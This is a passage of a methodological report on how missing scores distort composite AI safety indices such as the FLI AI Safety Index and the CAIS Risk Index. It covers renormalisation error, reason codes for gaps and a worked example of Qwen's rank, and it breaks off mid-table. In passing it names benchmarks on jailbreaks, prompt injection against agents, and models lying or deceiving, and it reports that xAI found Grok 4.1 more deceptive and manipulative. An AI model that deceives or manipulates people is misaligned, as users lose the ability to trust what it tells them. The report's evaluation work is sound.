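# Missing scores in composite AI safety indices: how they distort rankings and which reporting rules help

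## How a composite safety score is built

A composite AI safety index combines several measurements of safety into one score, which its publisher uses to rank AI models or the companies that develop them. Some of the measurements are automated tests, such as the share of hostile prompts that get a model to misbehave. Others are expert grades, such as a grade for a company's whistleblowing policy. Often a few measurements are missing because nobody ran the test on that model, the run failed, or the developer didn't share the result. The publisher then has to decide how to handle the missing scores, and that decision can change which model or company ranks first.

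Composite indices are much older than AI safety. Statisticians have long built them to compare countries on innovation, competitiveness or human development, and ranking AI models involves mostly the same tasks. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that found more than 160 such indices by 2006. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote the handbook with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The handbook is the standard guide to building these indices. The JRC describes it as the reference in the field, though as co-author it is not a neutral judge, and the European Commission's *Toolkit* page for index builders still offered it in December 2025.

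In this report, a *system* is a model or company that the index ranks. A *component* is a test, indicator or graded domain that enters the index. A *gap* is a component score that is missing for a given system.

### From raw results to one number

The builder of a composite score first chooses its components. The OECD advises starting from a definition of the thing to be measured, not from whatever data are available, which is hard when people disagree about the definition. For example, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, outside experts grade nine AI companies. Mistral, the French company that came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator covers the danger that anyone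 can train the safeguards out of a model once a company releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But the index does not treat openness purely as a fault. Another indicator, on user privacy, looks at whether customers can run the model on their own machines, which released weights allow.

Next, higher scores have to mean the same thing on every component. Safer models score lower on a test of how often attacks succeed, but higher on a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The builder reverses one of these scores, usually by subtracting it from its maximum.

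The scores also need a common scale, because adding a percentage to a letter grade is meaningless. A popular method, min-max, subtracts the lowest observed score from each score and divides by the range, so the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. Because the endpoints come from the observed scores, if the worst system's result is missing, the next-worst system gets 0 and every other score except the best changes. Fixed endpoints, such as 0 and 100 percent, avoid this problem.

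The index's developers then assign weights, which set how much each component counts. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too. The choice of weights can change rankings substantially. In the OECD handbook's running example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, Norway ranks 5th under one weighting method and 16th under another.

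Last, the builder combines the components. The usual rule is the weighted arithmetic mean:

Cₛ = w₁xₛ₁ + w₂xₛ₂ + … + wₙxₛₙ

Here Cₛ is the composite score of system s, n is the number of components, xₛₖ is the system's score on component k after any flipping and rescaling, and wₖ is that component's weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

An invented example with two systems, A and B, shows the arithmetic. Each component score is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer.

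| Component | Weight | A, raw | A, rescaled | B, raw | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 0.5 | 30% | 70 | 45% | 55 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 0.3 | 80% | 80 | 95% | 95 |
| Expert grade, out of 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75 |
| Composite score | | | 69 | | 71 |

A's sum is 35 + 24 + 10 = 69 and B's is 27.5 + 28.5 + 15 = 71, so B leads. But moving only a tenth of the total weight from the refusal test to the attack test would put A ahead, 68 to 67.

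Now suppose that nobody ran the refusal test on B. The formula no longer gives B a score, because one of its terms has no value. B's *coverage*, the share of the total weight for which it has scores, falls from 1 to 0.7. The two known terms come to 42.5, and the missing one could add anything from 0 to 30. B's true total is therefore between 42.5 and 72.5, which could put it anywhere from far below A's score to just above it.

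### Two working indices

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Internal and external testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use |
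| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, policy positions |

FLI staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

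Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score. FLI set no weights within domains, so reviewers could emphasize the indicators they thought mattered most. Reviewers also flip and rescale the indicators mentally when they assign letter grades, which are already on a common scale where higher is better. If a reviewer weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four Safety Frameworks indicators would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators for 1/60.

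Outsiders cannot reproduce an overall score exactly, because the scorecard gives domain results only as letters and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55, for example, but its published overall score is 2.66. Rounding probably explains the difference. FLI appears to round down to the nearest letter, since it lists 2.66 as a C+ even though a B- is worth 2.7.

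The second index is far simpler. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs a public AI Dashboard with a Risk Index for models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS tests the models itself, averages their scores on six tests and ranks them from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests are:

- **Agent Red Teaming**: how easily attackers can get an AI agent to break its rules.
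- **Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set**: how far a model helps with hazardous expert-level virology questions.
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration**: how far a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy on 2,500 hard academic questions.
- **MASK**: how easily pressure makes a model lie.
- **Machiavelli**: how much a model deceives in text-based games.
- **TextQuests Harm**: how often a model does wantonly harmful things in text adventure games.

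The virology test shows why a score's direction needs checking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes the score as a measure of how useful a model is at answering hazardous questions. FLI, which reprints the CAIS results, describes it as the rate at which models *refuse* those questions, which would make a high number good. The CAIS description must be right, because CAIS adds the score to its average without reversing it and calls a low average safe. A reader who relied on FLI's wording would mistake the models that help most with hazardous questions for the most cautious ones.

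Scale matters here too, even though all six scores run from 0 to 100. In the results that FLI reprints, models differ by up to 49 points on Agent Red Teaming but by only 14 on Machiavelli. The two tests have the same nominal weight, but Agent Red Teaming separates the models much more, so a missing score on it is more serious.

### Where a gap can sit

The two indices are nested. The six CAIS tests make up one of the nine Current Harms indicators, those indicators feed one of the six domain grades, and the domain grades feed the overall score. Scores can be missing at any of these levels. *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, a set of JRC training slides (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2019), uses a distinction from survey statistics between item nonresponse, where a respondent skips some of the questions, and unit nonresponse, where the respondent is absent. AI indices have more levels at which data can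 be missing than the two in this distinction.

The lowest level of a composite score is the single question within a test. A model may time out or reply in a form that the scoring program cannot read. If this happens often enough, the test result is worthless but may still look like a valid score. FLI's evidence includes HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. One of them is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 0.00. Random guessing would score higher, so unreadable answers are a likelier cause than extreme prejudice. The five printed scores average 0.70, but the printed average is 0.87, which is the average without BBQ. Whoever calculated that average evidently treated the zero as a missing score, but the table still shows it as a result.

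A system can lack scores for one whole test or for every benchmark suite in a domain. The CAIS results show "N/A" for Alibaba's Qwen model on Agent Red Teaming, and Meta's Muse Spark has no scores on CAIS or the other three benchmark suites in Current Harms.

Meta's missing scores become less visible at each level of aggregation. Its coverage in the CAIS index is zero. In Current Harms it lacks four of nine indicators, so its coverage there is 56% with equal weights, but the reviewers still gave it a D-. If all its other indicators count as scored, its coverage of the overall index is about 93%. The headline result, which places Meta fourth with 1.32, doesn't show that any scores are missing.

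The remaining level at which a score can be missing is the whole domain. Every company in the FLI index has a grade in every domain, partly because of the grading scale. For Risk Assessment, an F means "No credible assessment", so a company that publishes nothing can receive a grade where another index might leave a blank. FLI concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

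### Why people want one number, and what it hides

Most readers will not work through 37 indicators for nine companies. According to the OECD, a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, helps communication with the public, and promotes accountability. A company can ignore a poor result on an obscure test more easily than last place in a ranking that newspapers print.

The drawback of an arithmetic average is that high scores offset low ones. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators, another scores 6 on all four, and both average 6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. Neither safety index uses a geometric mean. Anthropic ranks first in the FLI index with a C+ overall and a D+ for Existential Safety, and the average is of little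 use to anyone who thinks that domain matters more than the other five combined.

The component scores also leave out information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which don't reflect how bad a failure would be or how often the situation arises. In one of their examples, a model refuses 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. These rates are similar, but exposure to failures on hateful requests is about six times as high when weighted by how often real users make each kind of request.

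A gap adds a further kind of hiding, because an average of five tests looks exactly like an average of six.

### Missing data in the standard guide

The handbook sets out ten steps: a theoretical framework, data selection, imputation of missing data (filling gaps with estimates), multivariate analysis, normalisation, weighting and aggregation, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, a return to the underlying data, links to other indicators, and visualisation. Three of these steps deal with missing data. In step 2 the builder tabulates which data are available for whom. In step 3 the builder fills the gaps and records how reliable each filled value is. In step 7 the builder varies the method of filling, along with the weights and other choices, to see whether the ranking changes.

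The OECD expects a complete data set by the end of step 3. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, a short version from the JRC, is less strict and advises builders to decide carefully whether to impute at all. It also suggests aiming for at least 65% data coverage for each indicator and each country. Meta would meet that threshold on the FLI index as a whole but not within Current Harms.

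Both guides were written for national statistics and fit AI imperfectly. The CAIS results in the FLI index cover eight models and six tests, which is little data for estimating missing scores. The more serious problem is that most methods of filling gaps assume that, once the other data are taken into account, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how bad it would have been. The OECD admits that no statistical test can detect when that assumption fails, so the index's builder needs to know why each score is missing.

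## Recording why each score is missing

The builder of an index should record why each score is missing before choosing a rule for handling it. A score may be missing because the test makes no sense for the model, or because the developer ran the test and withheld a result it disliked, and one rule won't suit both cases. The record can simply be a second table of the same shape as the score table, with a short code for each missing score and a note of the evidence for that code.

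Some publishers already do part of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It uses "None found" where a search turned up no public information, "None" where the researchers confirmed that something didn't exist, and "Not applicable" where a question didn't fit the agent. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark tables are less precise. They have "Not available" for Meta's model and "N/A" for the missing Qwen score, with no cause given for either.

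### Reason codes

Six codes cover most of the missing scores in AI safety data. A missing score is coded *not applicable* when the test doesn't fit the system. For example, Meta's open Llama 4 models can't generate images, so a test of image watermarking doesn't apply to them.

*Not run* means somebody could have run the test but didn't, usually because of cost or timing. Evaluations use a lot of computing power, which is why large organisations run most leaderboards, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). Even rich developers skip expensive tests for some versions of a model. For example, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 helps people with dangerous biology, but none for the later Opus 4.7.

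*No access* means that the tester couldn't use the model. For example, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Nobody else could test it until the public release on July 9.

A run counts as *failed or blocked* when the tester started it but got no usable score, perhaps because requests timed out or a safety filter cut off the answers. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, lacks 232 outputs (1.15%), and the gaps are unevenly spread. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 77 of them, all in workplace chat, where it lacks 29% of its outputs. A planned log of failed calls would show what went wrong.

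*Withheld* means that someone has the result but hasn't published it. The developer isn't always responsible. OpenAI told FLI that some outside evaluators, including government testers in the US and Britain, prefer to keep their full findings private. Details of chemical and biological tests can also be too dangerous to publish. For such cases, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends showing the details to an independent party who can publicly vouch for the work.

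Finally, a test may be *retired*. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face, replaced several tests once they became too easy for models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), so newer models can't have scores on it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for test results, with an optional field where developers can mark a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded.

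An outsider will also need a seventh code, *unknown*. For example, the Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the public record can't show whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

Asking the developer can establish why a score is missing. FLI found no sign that Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had let outsiders test their models before release. Of these five, only Z.ai answered FLI's survey, and it confirmed that it had commissioned no such testing. Z.ai's gap therefore gets the code "not run", while the other four stay "unknown". But many companies don't reply. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and the developers of only 4 of the 30 agents sent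 substantive comments.

### Rubin's three classes

The codes record why each score is missing, but to choose a rule, the builder also has to judge whether the missing scores would have resembled the published ones. For this, statisticians use a classification that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Let y be the score a system would get on a test, x everything on record about that system (its other scores, its developer, its release date), and M a marker that equals 1 if y is missing.

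- **Missing completely at random**: P(M = 1 | x, y) = P(M = 1). Every system has the same chance of a gap. Domínguez-Torreiro compares this to rolling a die.
- **Missing at random**: P(M = 1 | x, y) = P(M = 1 | x). The chance of a gap may depend on facts on record but, given those facts, not on the missing score. In a survey, people with less education might skip the question about income more often, but equally often whether they earn a lot or a little for their level of education.
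- **Missing not at random**: P(M = 1 | x, y) still depends on y after x is taken into account. High earners might skip the question because their income is high.

The second name is confusing, because gaps that are "missing at random" can follow a clear pattern. For example, small developers might never run an expensive test that large ones always run. Those gaps still belong in the second class if developer size fully explains them, but the builder then has no small developer's score to learn from.

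A builder can sometimes rule out the first class. If small developers have far more gaps than large ones, the gaps aren't completely random. Separating the second class from the third is harder. Suppose ten similar models are due to take a refusal test, and the five with published scores average 80. The other five developers may have run out of money before testing models that would also have averaged 80, or they may have run the test, averaged 40 and not published the results. The true average for all ten is 80 in the first case and 60 in the second, but the builder has the same five scores and five blanks in both, so no calculation on the table can tell the cases apart.

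In symbols, "missing at random" means that

P(y | x, M = 1) = P(y | x, M = 0)

The assumption is that, among systems with the same recorded facts, missing scores follow the same distribution as published ones. The table contains only the published scores, so no statistical test on it can detect a failure of the assumption. Evidence has to come from outside the table, such as a survey answer, a log of failed runs or a later test by someone else.

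Domínguez-Torreiro writes that some methods built for the second class still work well on data from the third. That may be true for tables of a hundred countries and dozens of related indicators, but there is less reason to expect it for an index of nine companies, some of which choose what to disclose.

### Which codes belong in which class

| Code | Usual class | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | None, because there is no true score | |
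| Not run | Missing at random, given budget and release date | The developer skips a test because it expects a bad score |
| No access | Missing at random, given the type of release | Officials restrict the model because it is dangerous |
| Failed or blocked | Completely at random, for timeouts | A safety filter stops the hazardous questions |
| Withheld | Not at random | A confidentiality rule covers good and bad results alike |
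| Retired | Missing at random, given release date | A developer calls a test outdated after doing badly on it |
| Unknown | Not at random, if the developer controls the result | Outsiders run the test |

These are defaults, and I would expect a careful builder to overrule some of them.

 Two of the exceptions matter especially for safety scores.

The first reason a score may be missing is restricted access. The limit on GPT-5.6 gave officials time to assess its capabilities, and the US government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. If a component measures how much a model helps hackers, the most worrying models may lack scores even though nobody is hiding anything.

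Discarding blanks caused by safety filters biases scores in the opposite direction. A model that returns a blank when someone asks a hazardous question would probably do well on a refusal test, so a tester who discards the blanks also discards the model's safest behaviour. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests a statistical method on simulated gaps. It lists safety refusals, along with timeouts, as causes of data missing completely at random, but also lists safety mechanisms as a cause of data missing not at random. The second classification is right for a safety index, because the hazard that triggers the filter is what the test measures.

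### How many results are missing

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, has two tables of the results that developers published for seven leading models. One covers nine tests of capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and the other covers nine tests of "responsible AI", including social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

| Developer | Model | Capability tests reported | Responsible-AI tests reported |
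|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral | Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Total | | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Of the 63 responsible-AI cells, 58 are empty, compared with 27 of the 63 capability cells. An empty cell doesn't prove that a developer published no safety results. For example, according to FLI, xAI's document on Grok 4.1 gives results for the honesty test MASK and for sycophancy, but neither is among Stanford's nine tests. Stanford HAI notes that the leading companies test for safety internally but rarely publish results on a shared set of tests.

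The pattern is similar for agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents. Of the 240 cells about safety, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 92 (8%) of the other 1,110. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Business agents lacked 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives slightly different figures, including 198 empty cells overall where the paper has 227.

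*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study by the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The researchers covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the search, which looked for third-party work on each topic and so would have missed outsiders who tested nothing. But some gaps in developers' reporting are large even without the comparison. Only 8% of their release reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

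The FLI index contains both kinds of data. Outsiders ran the six CAIS tests, and 47 of the 54 cells for the nine companies have scores. Six of the seven gaps are Meta's, and the seventh is Qwen's. The gaps are larger where FLI depends on disclosure. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, and FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine on whether independent experts had reviewed the company's own safety evaluations.

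FLI's grades have gaps too, since not all seven reviewers graded every domain. These gaps are less troubling because their cause is on record and unrelated to how well any company did: FLI assigned domains by expertise.

### Are the gaps missing not at random?

*GardenBench* (2026) repeats the common charge that developers publish results from the tests on which their models do well and withhold the rest. If so, the missing scores should be worse than the published scores of comparable models. There is evidence from other fields that poor performers withhold results, but the evidence for AI safety is mostly indirect.

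Stanford's tables rule out some innocent explanations for missing scores. OpenAI reported eight capability results and one responsible-AI result for the same model, so neither lack of access nor the release date can explain the difference. Cost is a weak explanation too, because the social-bias test BBQ is much cheaper to run than a test that has the model repair real software. However, the tables show only that developers neglect a certain kind of test. If a company never reports BBQ, whatever its model scores, the gap doesn't depend on the score. The contrast is also milder for agents, since developers reported capability benchmarks for only 9 of the 30 agents and internal safety results for 5.

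The pattern is more striking in FLI's survey, where the five companies that answered are the top five in the ranking. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. But the survey itself affects the ranking, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Also, only 0.01 separates Z.ai, in fifth place, from Alibaba, the highest-ranked company that did not answer.

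Reuel and colleagues came closest to direct evidence in September 2025, when they carried out ten interviews with people at AI developers. One said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others blamed a shortage of staff and of good methods. The shortage of methods is a convincing explanation for gaps in privacy reporting, which few developers ever did well, but not for gaps in environmental reporting, which developers used to do and largely stopped after 2023. Still, ten anonymous interviews about social impacts can't establish why a company left out, say, a jailbreak test.

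Some evidence suggests that missing scores don't always hide bad results. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's data, 181 of 4,576 models had incomplete results, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports no link between these gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, as would be expected if the gaps were completely random. But the leaderboard ran the tests itself, so developers could not withhold bad scores, and it never covered proprietary models. Developers also sometimes publish unfavorable results. According to FLI, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than before.

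Meta's gap in the FLI index doesn't fit the charge well either. Outsiders run all four benchmark suites that lack a Meta score, so Meta couldn't have held back the results, though it could have limited access to the model. One shared cause, such as access or timing, is more likely than a separate problem with each suite. *SlopBench* later tested the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, which suggests any obstacle was temporary. For now, the right code for Meta's missing scores is "unknown".

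On this evidence, a builder can provisionally treat gaps in tests that outsiders run as missing at random, unless a code suggests otherwise. The same assumption isn't safe for results that developers choose whether to publish. Somebody could check it directly by running the same test on models with and without a developer-published score and comparing the two groups. Existing data allow few such comparisons. In the *Evaluation Cards* collection of about 102,000 results, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so outsiders have also measured few of the published scores.

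## What happens when only the available scores are averaged

Once the builder has recorded why scores are missing, the simplest way to get a ranking is to skip the gaps and average whatever is left. This is *renormalization*, and it is the usual default. Often nobody chooses it on purpose, since the averaging function in a spreadsheet ignores empty cells. In a weighted index, the builder adds up the weighted scores that exist and divides by the sum of their weights:

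m = (sum of wₖxₛₖ over the available components) ÷ (sum of wₖ over the same components)

Here m is the published score of system s, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. In the earlier example of the invented systems A and B, B led by 71 to 69 when its refusal score of 95 was included. Without the refusal test, B's two remaining weighted scores give it a renormalized score of (27.5 + 15) ÷ 0.7 = 60.7, well behind A's 69.

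### The size of the error

Let w be the weight of the missing component, so that coverage is 1 − w, and let x be the score that nobody has seen. The available components contribute (1 − w)m to the full score and the missing one contributes wx:

full score = (1 − w)m + wx

Subtracting this from the published score m gives the error:

published score − full score = w(m − x)

For system B the error is 0.3 × (60.7 − 95), or about −10.3, which is the difference between 60.7 and 71. If several components are missing, w is their combined weight and x is their weighted average.

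The error disappears only if the system's score on the missing component would have equaled its average on the others. Otherwise, leaving the component out helps a system that would have done worse on it than that average and hurts one that would have done better. On an index where lower scores mean greater safety, a negative error makes a system look safer than its complete scores would.

The builder knows w and m but not x. If scores run from 0 to 100, the full score must lie in a range 100w points wide. The range is 16.7 points for one missing test out of six, and 2.7 points for one missing indicator out of 37. Renormalization is therefore much riskier in a small index than in a large one.

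### Shadow imputation

Renormalizing gives exactly the same result as filling the gap with the system's own average, although builders who do it often think of it as leaving the data alone. If x equals m in the formula above, the full score is also m.

Statisticians at the JRC call this *shadow imputation*. *COIN Tool (beta version)* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), the manual for the JRC's spreadsheet for building and checking composite indices, has a section on it. According to the manual, not imputing a missing score is equivalent to filling it in with the system's score on the indicator's "sub-pillar", the small group of related indicators to which it belongs. If the system has no score for that group either, the implied value comes from the next level up. One tab of the spreadsheet writes these implied values into the empty cells and marks them in green, so builders can see what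 they have assumed.

In *Step 3*, a 2021 set of JRC training slides, Domínguez-Torreiro calls ignoring missing values "a subtle form of imputation" and adds that it gives those being ranked a reason not to report low performance.

The implied value also depends on where in the index the averaging happens. Suppose an index has two equally weighted domains with two tests each. A system scores 40 on one test in the first domain, lacks the other, and scores 80 on both tests in the second. Averaging within each domain first gives domain scores of 40 and 80, and an index score of 60. Pooling the three available scores gives an index score of 66.7. The first method is equivalent to filling the gap with 40, and the second to filling it with 66.7. If the methods note says only "missing values were ignored", readers can't tell which index score to expect.

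Averaging within domains usually makes more sense, because related tests are a better guide to the missing score. But in the example, it gives the test with a score of 40 half of the index's weight instead of a quarter. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, warn that the available indicators in an incomplete group may dominate it and push ranks up or down.

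A common scale doesn't remove the problem. Two tests can both run from 0 to 100 while most systems score about 20 on one and 80 on the other, so a system's average over some tests can be a poor predictor of its score on another. Some index builders rescale each component by subtracting the average score of all systems and dividing by the standard deviation. Renormalizing after that step requires a milder assumption, that the system would be about as far above or below average on the missing test as it is on the others. CAIS averages the scores without rescaling them.

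### When the order reverses

An error matters for the ranking only if it is larger than the distance between two systems. Suppose one system has a gap, its rival has none, and the system with the gap leads by L points. The published order is wrong if the gap flatters the leader by more than L. Since the error is w times the difference between m and x, this happens when the missing score would have been worse than the leader's own average by more than

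L ÷ w

With six equally weighted tests, w is 1/6, so a one-point lead is safe only if the missing score would have been at most six points below the leader's average. A 20-point lead is always safe, because the missing score would have to be more than 120 points below that average to reverse it, which is impossible on a 0 to 100 scale.

The same condition applies when the system with the missing score is behind, as B was. A led by 8.3 points, so to overtake it B needed to score more than 27.6 points (8.3 ÷ 0.3) above its own average on the refusal test. B would have scored 34.3 points above that average.

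If both systems have missing scores, the builder has to compare the two errors. These partly cancel when both systems lack the same component and would have done about equally badly on it. A test that no system took therefore tends to distort the ranking less than a test that only one system skipped.

### Qwen's fifth place

A real case appears in the CAIS results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on May 15, 2026, and included in its grading sheets. The table below sorts the models by their published averages. Lower scores are safer on every test.

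| Place | Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| 3 | Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| 4 | GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
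| 5 | Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba) | N/A | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.32 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| 8 | Mistral Large 2512 | 90.91 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.27 |
| – | Muse Spark (Meta) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Not available |

Qwen's five scores add up to 281.6, and dividing by five gives 56.32, so its published average is renormalized. The other seven averages cover six tests. FLI prints all eight in one row without noting that Qwen's covers only five. The Center for AI Safety says its dashboard gives "apples-to-apples comparisons" because it runs the same evaluations on every model, but in this row that is true only of the seven models with all six scores.

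Publishing 56.32 amounts to assuming that Qwen would also have scored 56.32 on Agent Red Teaming. This looks optimistic, because five of the seven models with a result on that test scored between 68 and 91, and the average of all seven is 71.7. The exceptions are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two safest models in the table.

Qwen's lead over Gemini is also very small. Gemini's six scores total 346.1, so Qwen stays ahead only if its missing red-teaming score would have been below 64.5. GLM, whose scores total 327.1, is just ahead of Qwen, and Qwen would have overtaken it with a score below 45.5. Qwen's fifth place is therefore correct only if the missing score is between 45.5 and 64.5. The other seven models' red-teaming scores all fall outside that range, two below it and five above.

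#### Deleting scores that exist

Deleting a known score and recomputing the average directly tests how well renormalization works on this table. Without its red-teaming score, Grok 4.3 would average 38.5 instead of 47.1 and would pass GPT-5.5 into second place. DeepSeek would climb from seventh to fourth without its own. Six of the seven models would look safer if their red-teaming score were missing, and GPT-5.5 would look slightly worse. The average change is 3.9 points in the model's favour, which is large for the middle of this table, where just 5.7 points separate fourth place from seventh.

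A gap on a test with low scores has the opposite effect. If Grok's score of 3.9 on TextQuests Harm were missing, its average would rise to 55.7 and Grok would fall to fourth. So Grok could look much safer or much more dangerous depending only on which of the two tests is missing.

#### Might Qwen have done well?

Some evidence suggests that Qwen would do well in red-teaming. The HELM Safety results that FLI prints include HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Higher scores are safer, and Qwen scores 0.99 out of 1, the same as GPT-5.5 and above Claude's 0.94. GPT-5.5 and Claude have the best red-teaming scores. If Qwen would score similarly in red-teaming, it belongs in fourth place, and renormalization has moved it down one position.

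But Grok scores 0.91 on HarmBench and 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming, so a model can do well on the first and very badly on the second. Agent Red Teaming tests agents, which also have to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with, and resisting ordinary jailbreaks may not be enough for that. A score above 64.5 seems more likely to me than one below 45.5, but not by enough to move Qwen to sixth with confidence.

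The gap probably has little effect on FLI's ranking of companies, because the CAIS results make up only 1/54 of the overall score if reviewers weight the indicators equally. The gap matters more to anyone who uses the CAIS average on its own to compare models.

#### Averaging ranks instead

Saisana and colleagues point out that missing scores also distort ranks, so averaging each system's ranks instead of its scores does not avoid the problem. Only seven of the eight models have a red-teaming score, so the worst of them ranks seventh on that test, while the worst model on a test with full coverage ranks eighth. Averaging ranks therefore favors the models that took a test with missing scores.

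The Borda rule, which gives a system one point for each system it outscores, errs in the other direction. GPT-5.5 has the best red-teaming score but gets only six points for it, while first place on a test with scores for all eight models is worth seven. These effects are small when only one of eight models is missing a score, but they grow as more scores are missing from a test.

### What simulations add

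A simulation can show how often renormalization goes wrong because the researcher sets the true order in advance, whereas nobody knows the true order behind a single table of scores. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) invented systems with known abilities and tests with known difficulties, generated pass/fail results, removed some of them and ranked the systems by the simple average of the rest. Kang then compared that ranking with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

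Kang simulated four settings, each with 20 random seeds.

| Setting | Systems and tests | Results present | Difficulty gap | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 12 models, 8 tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 |
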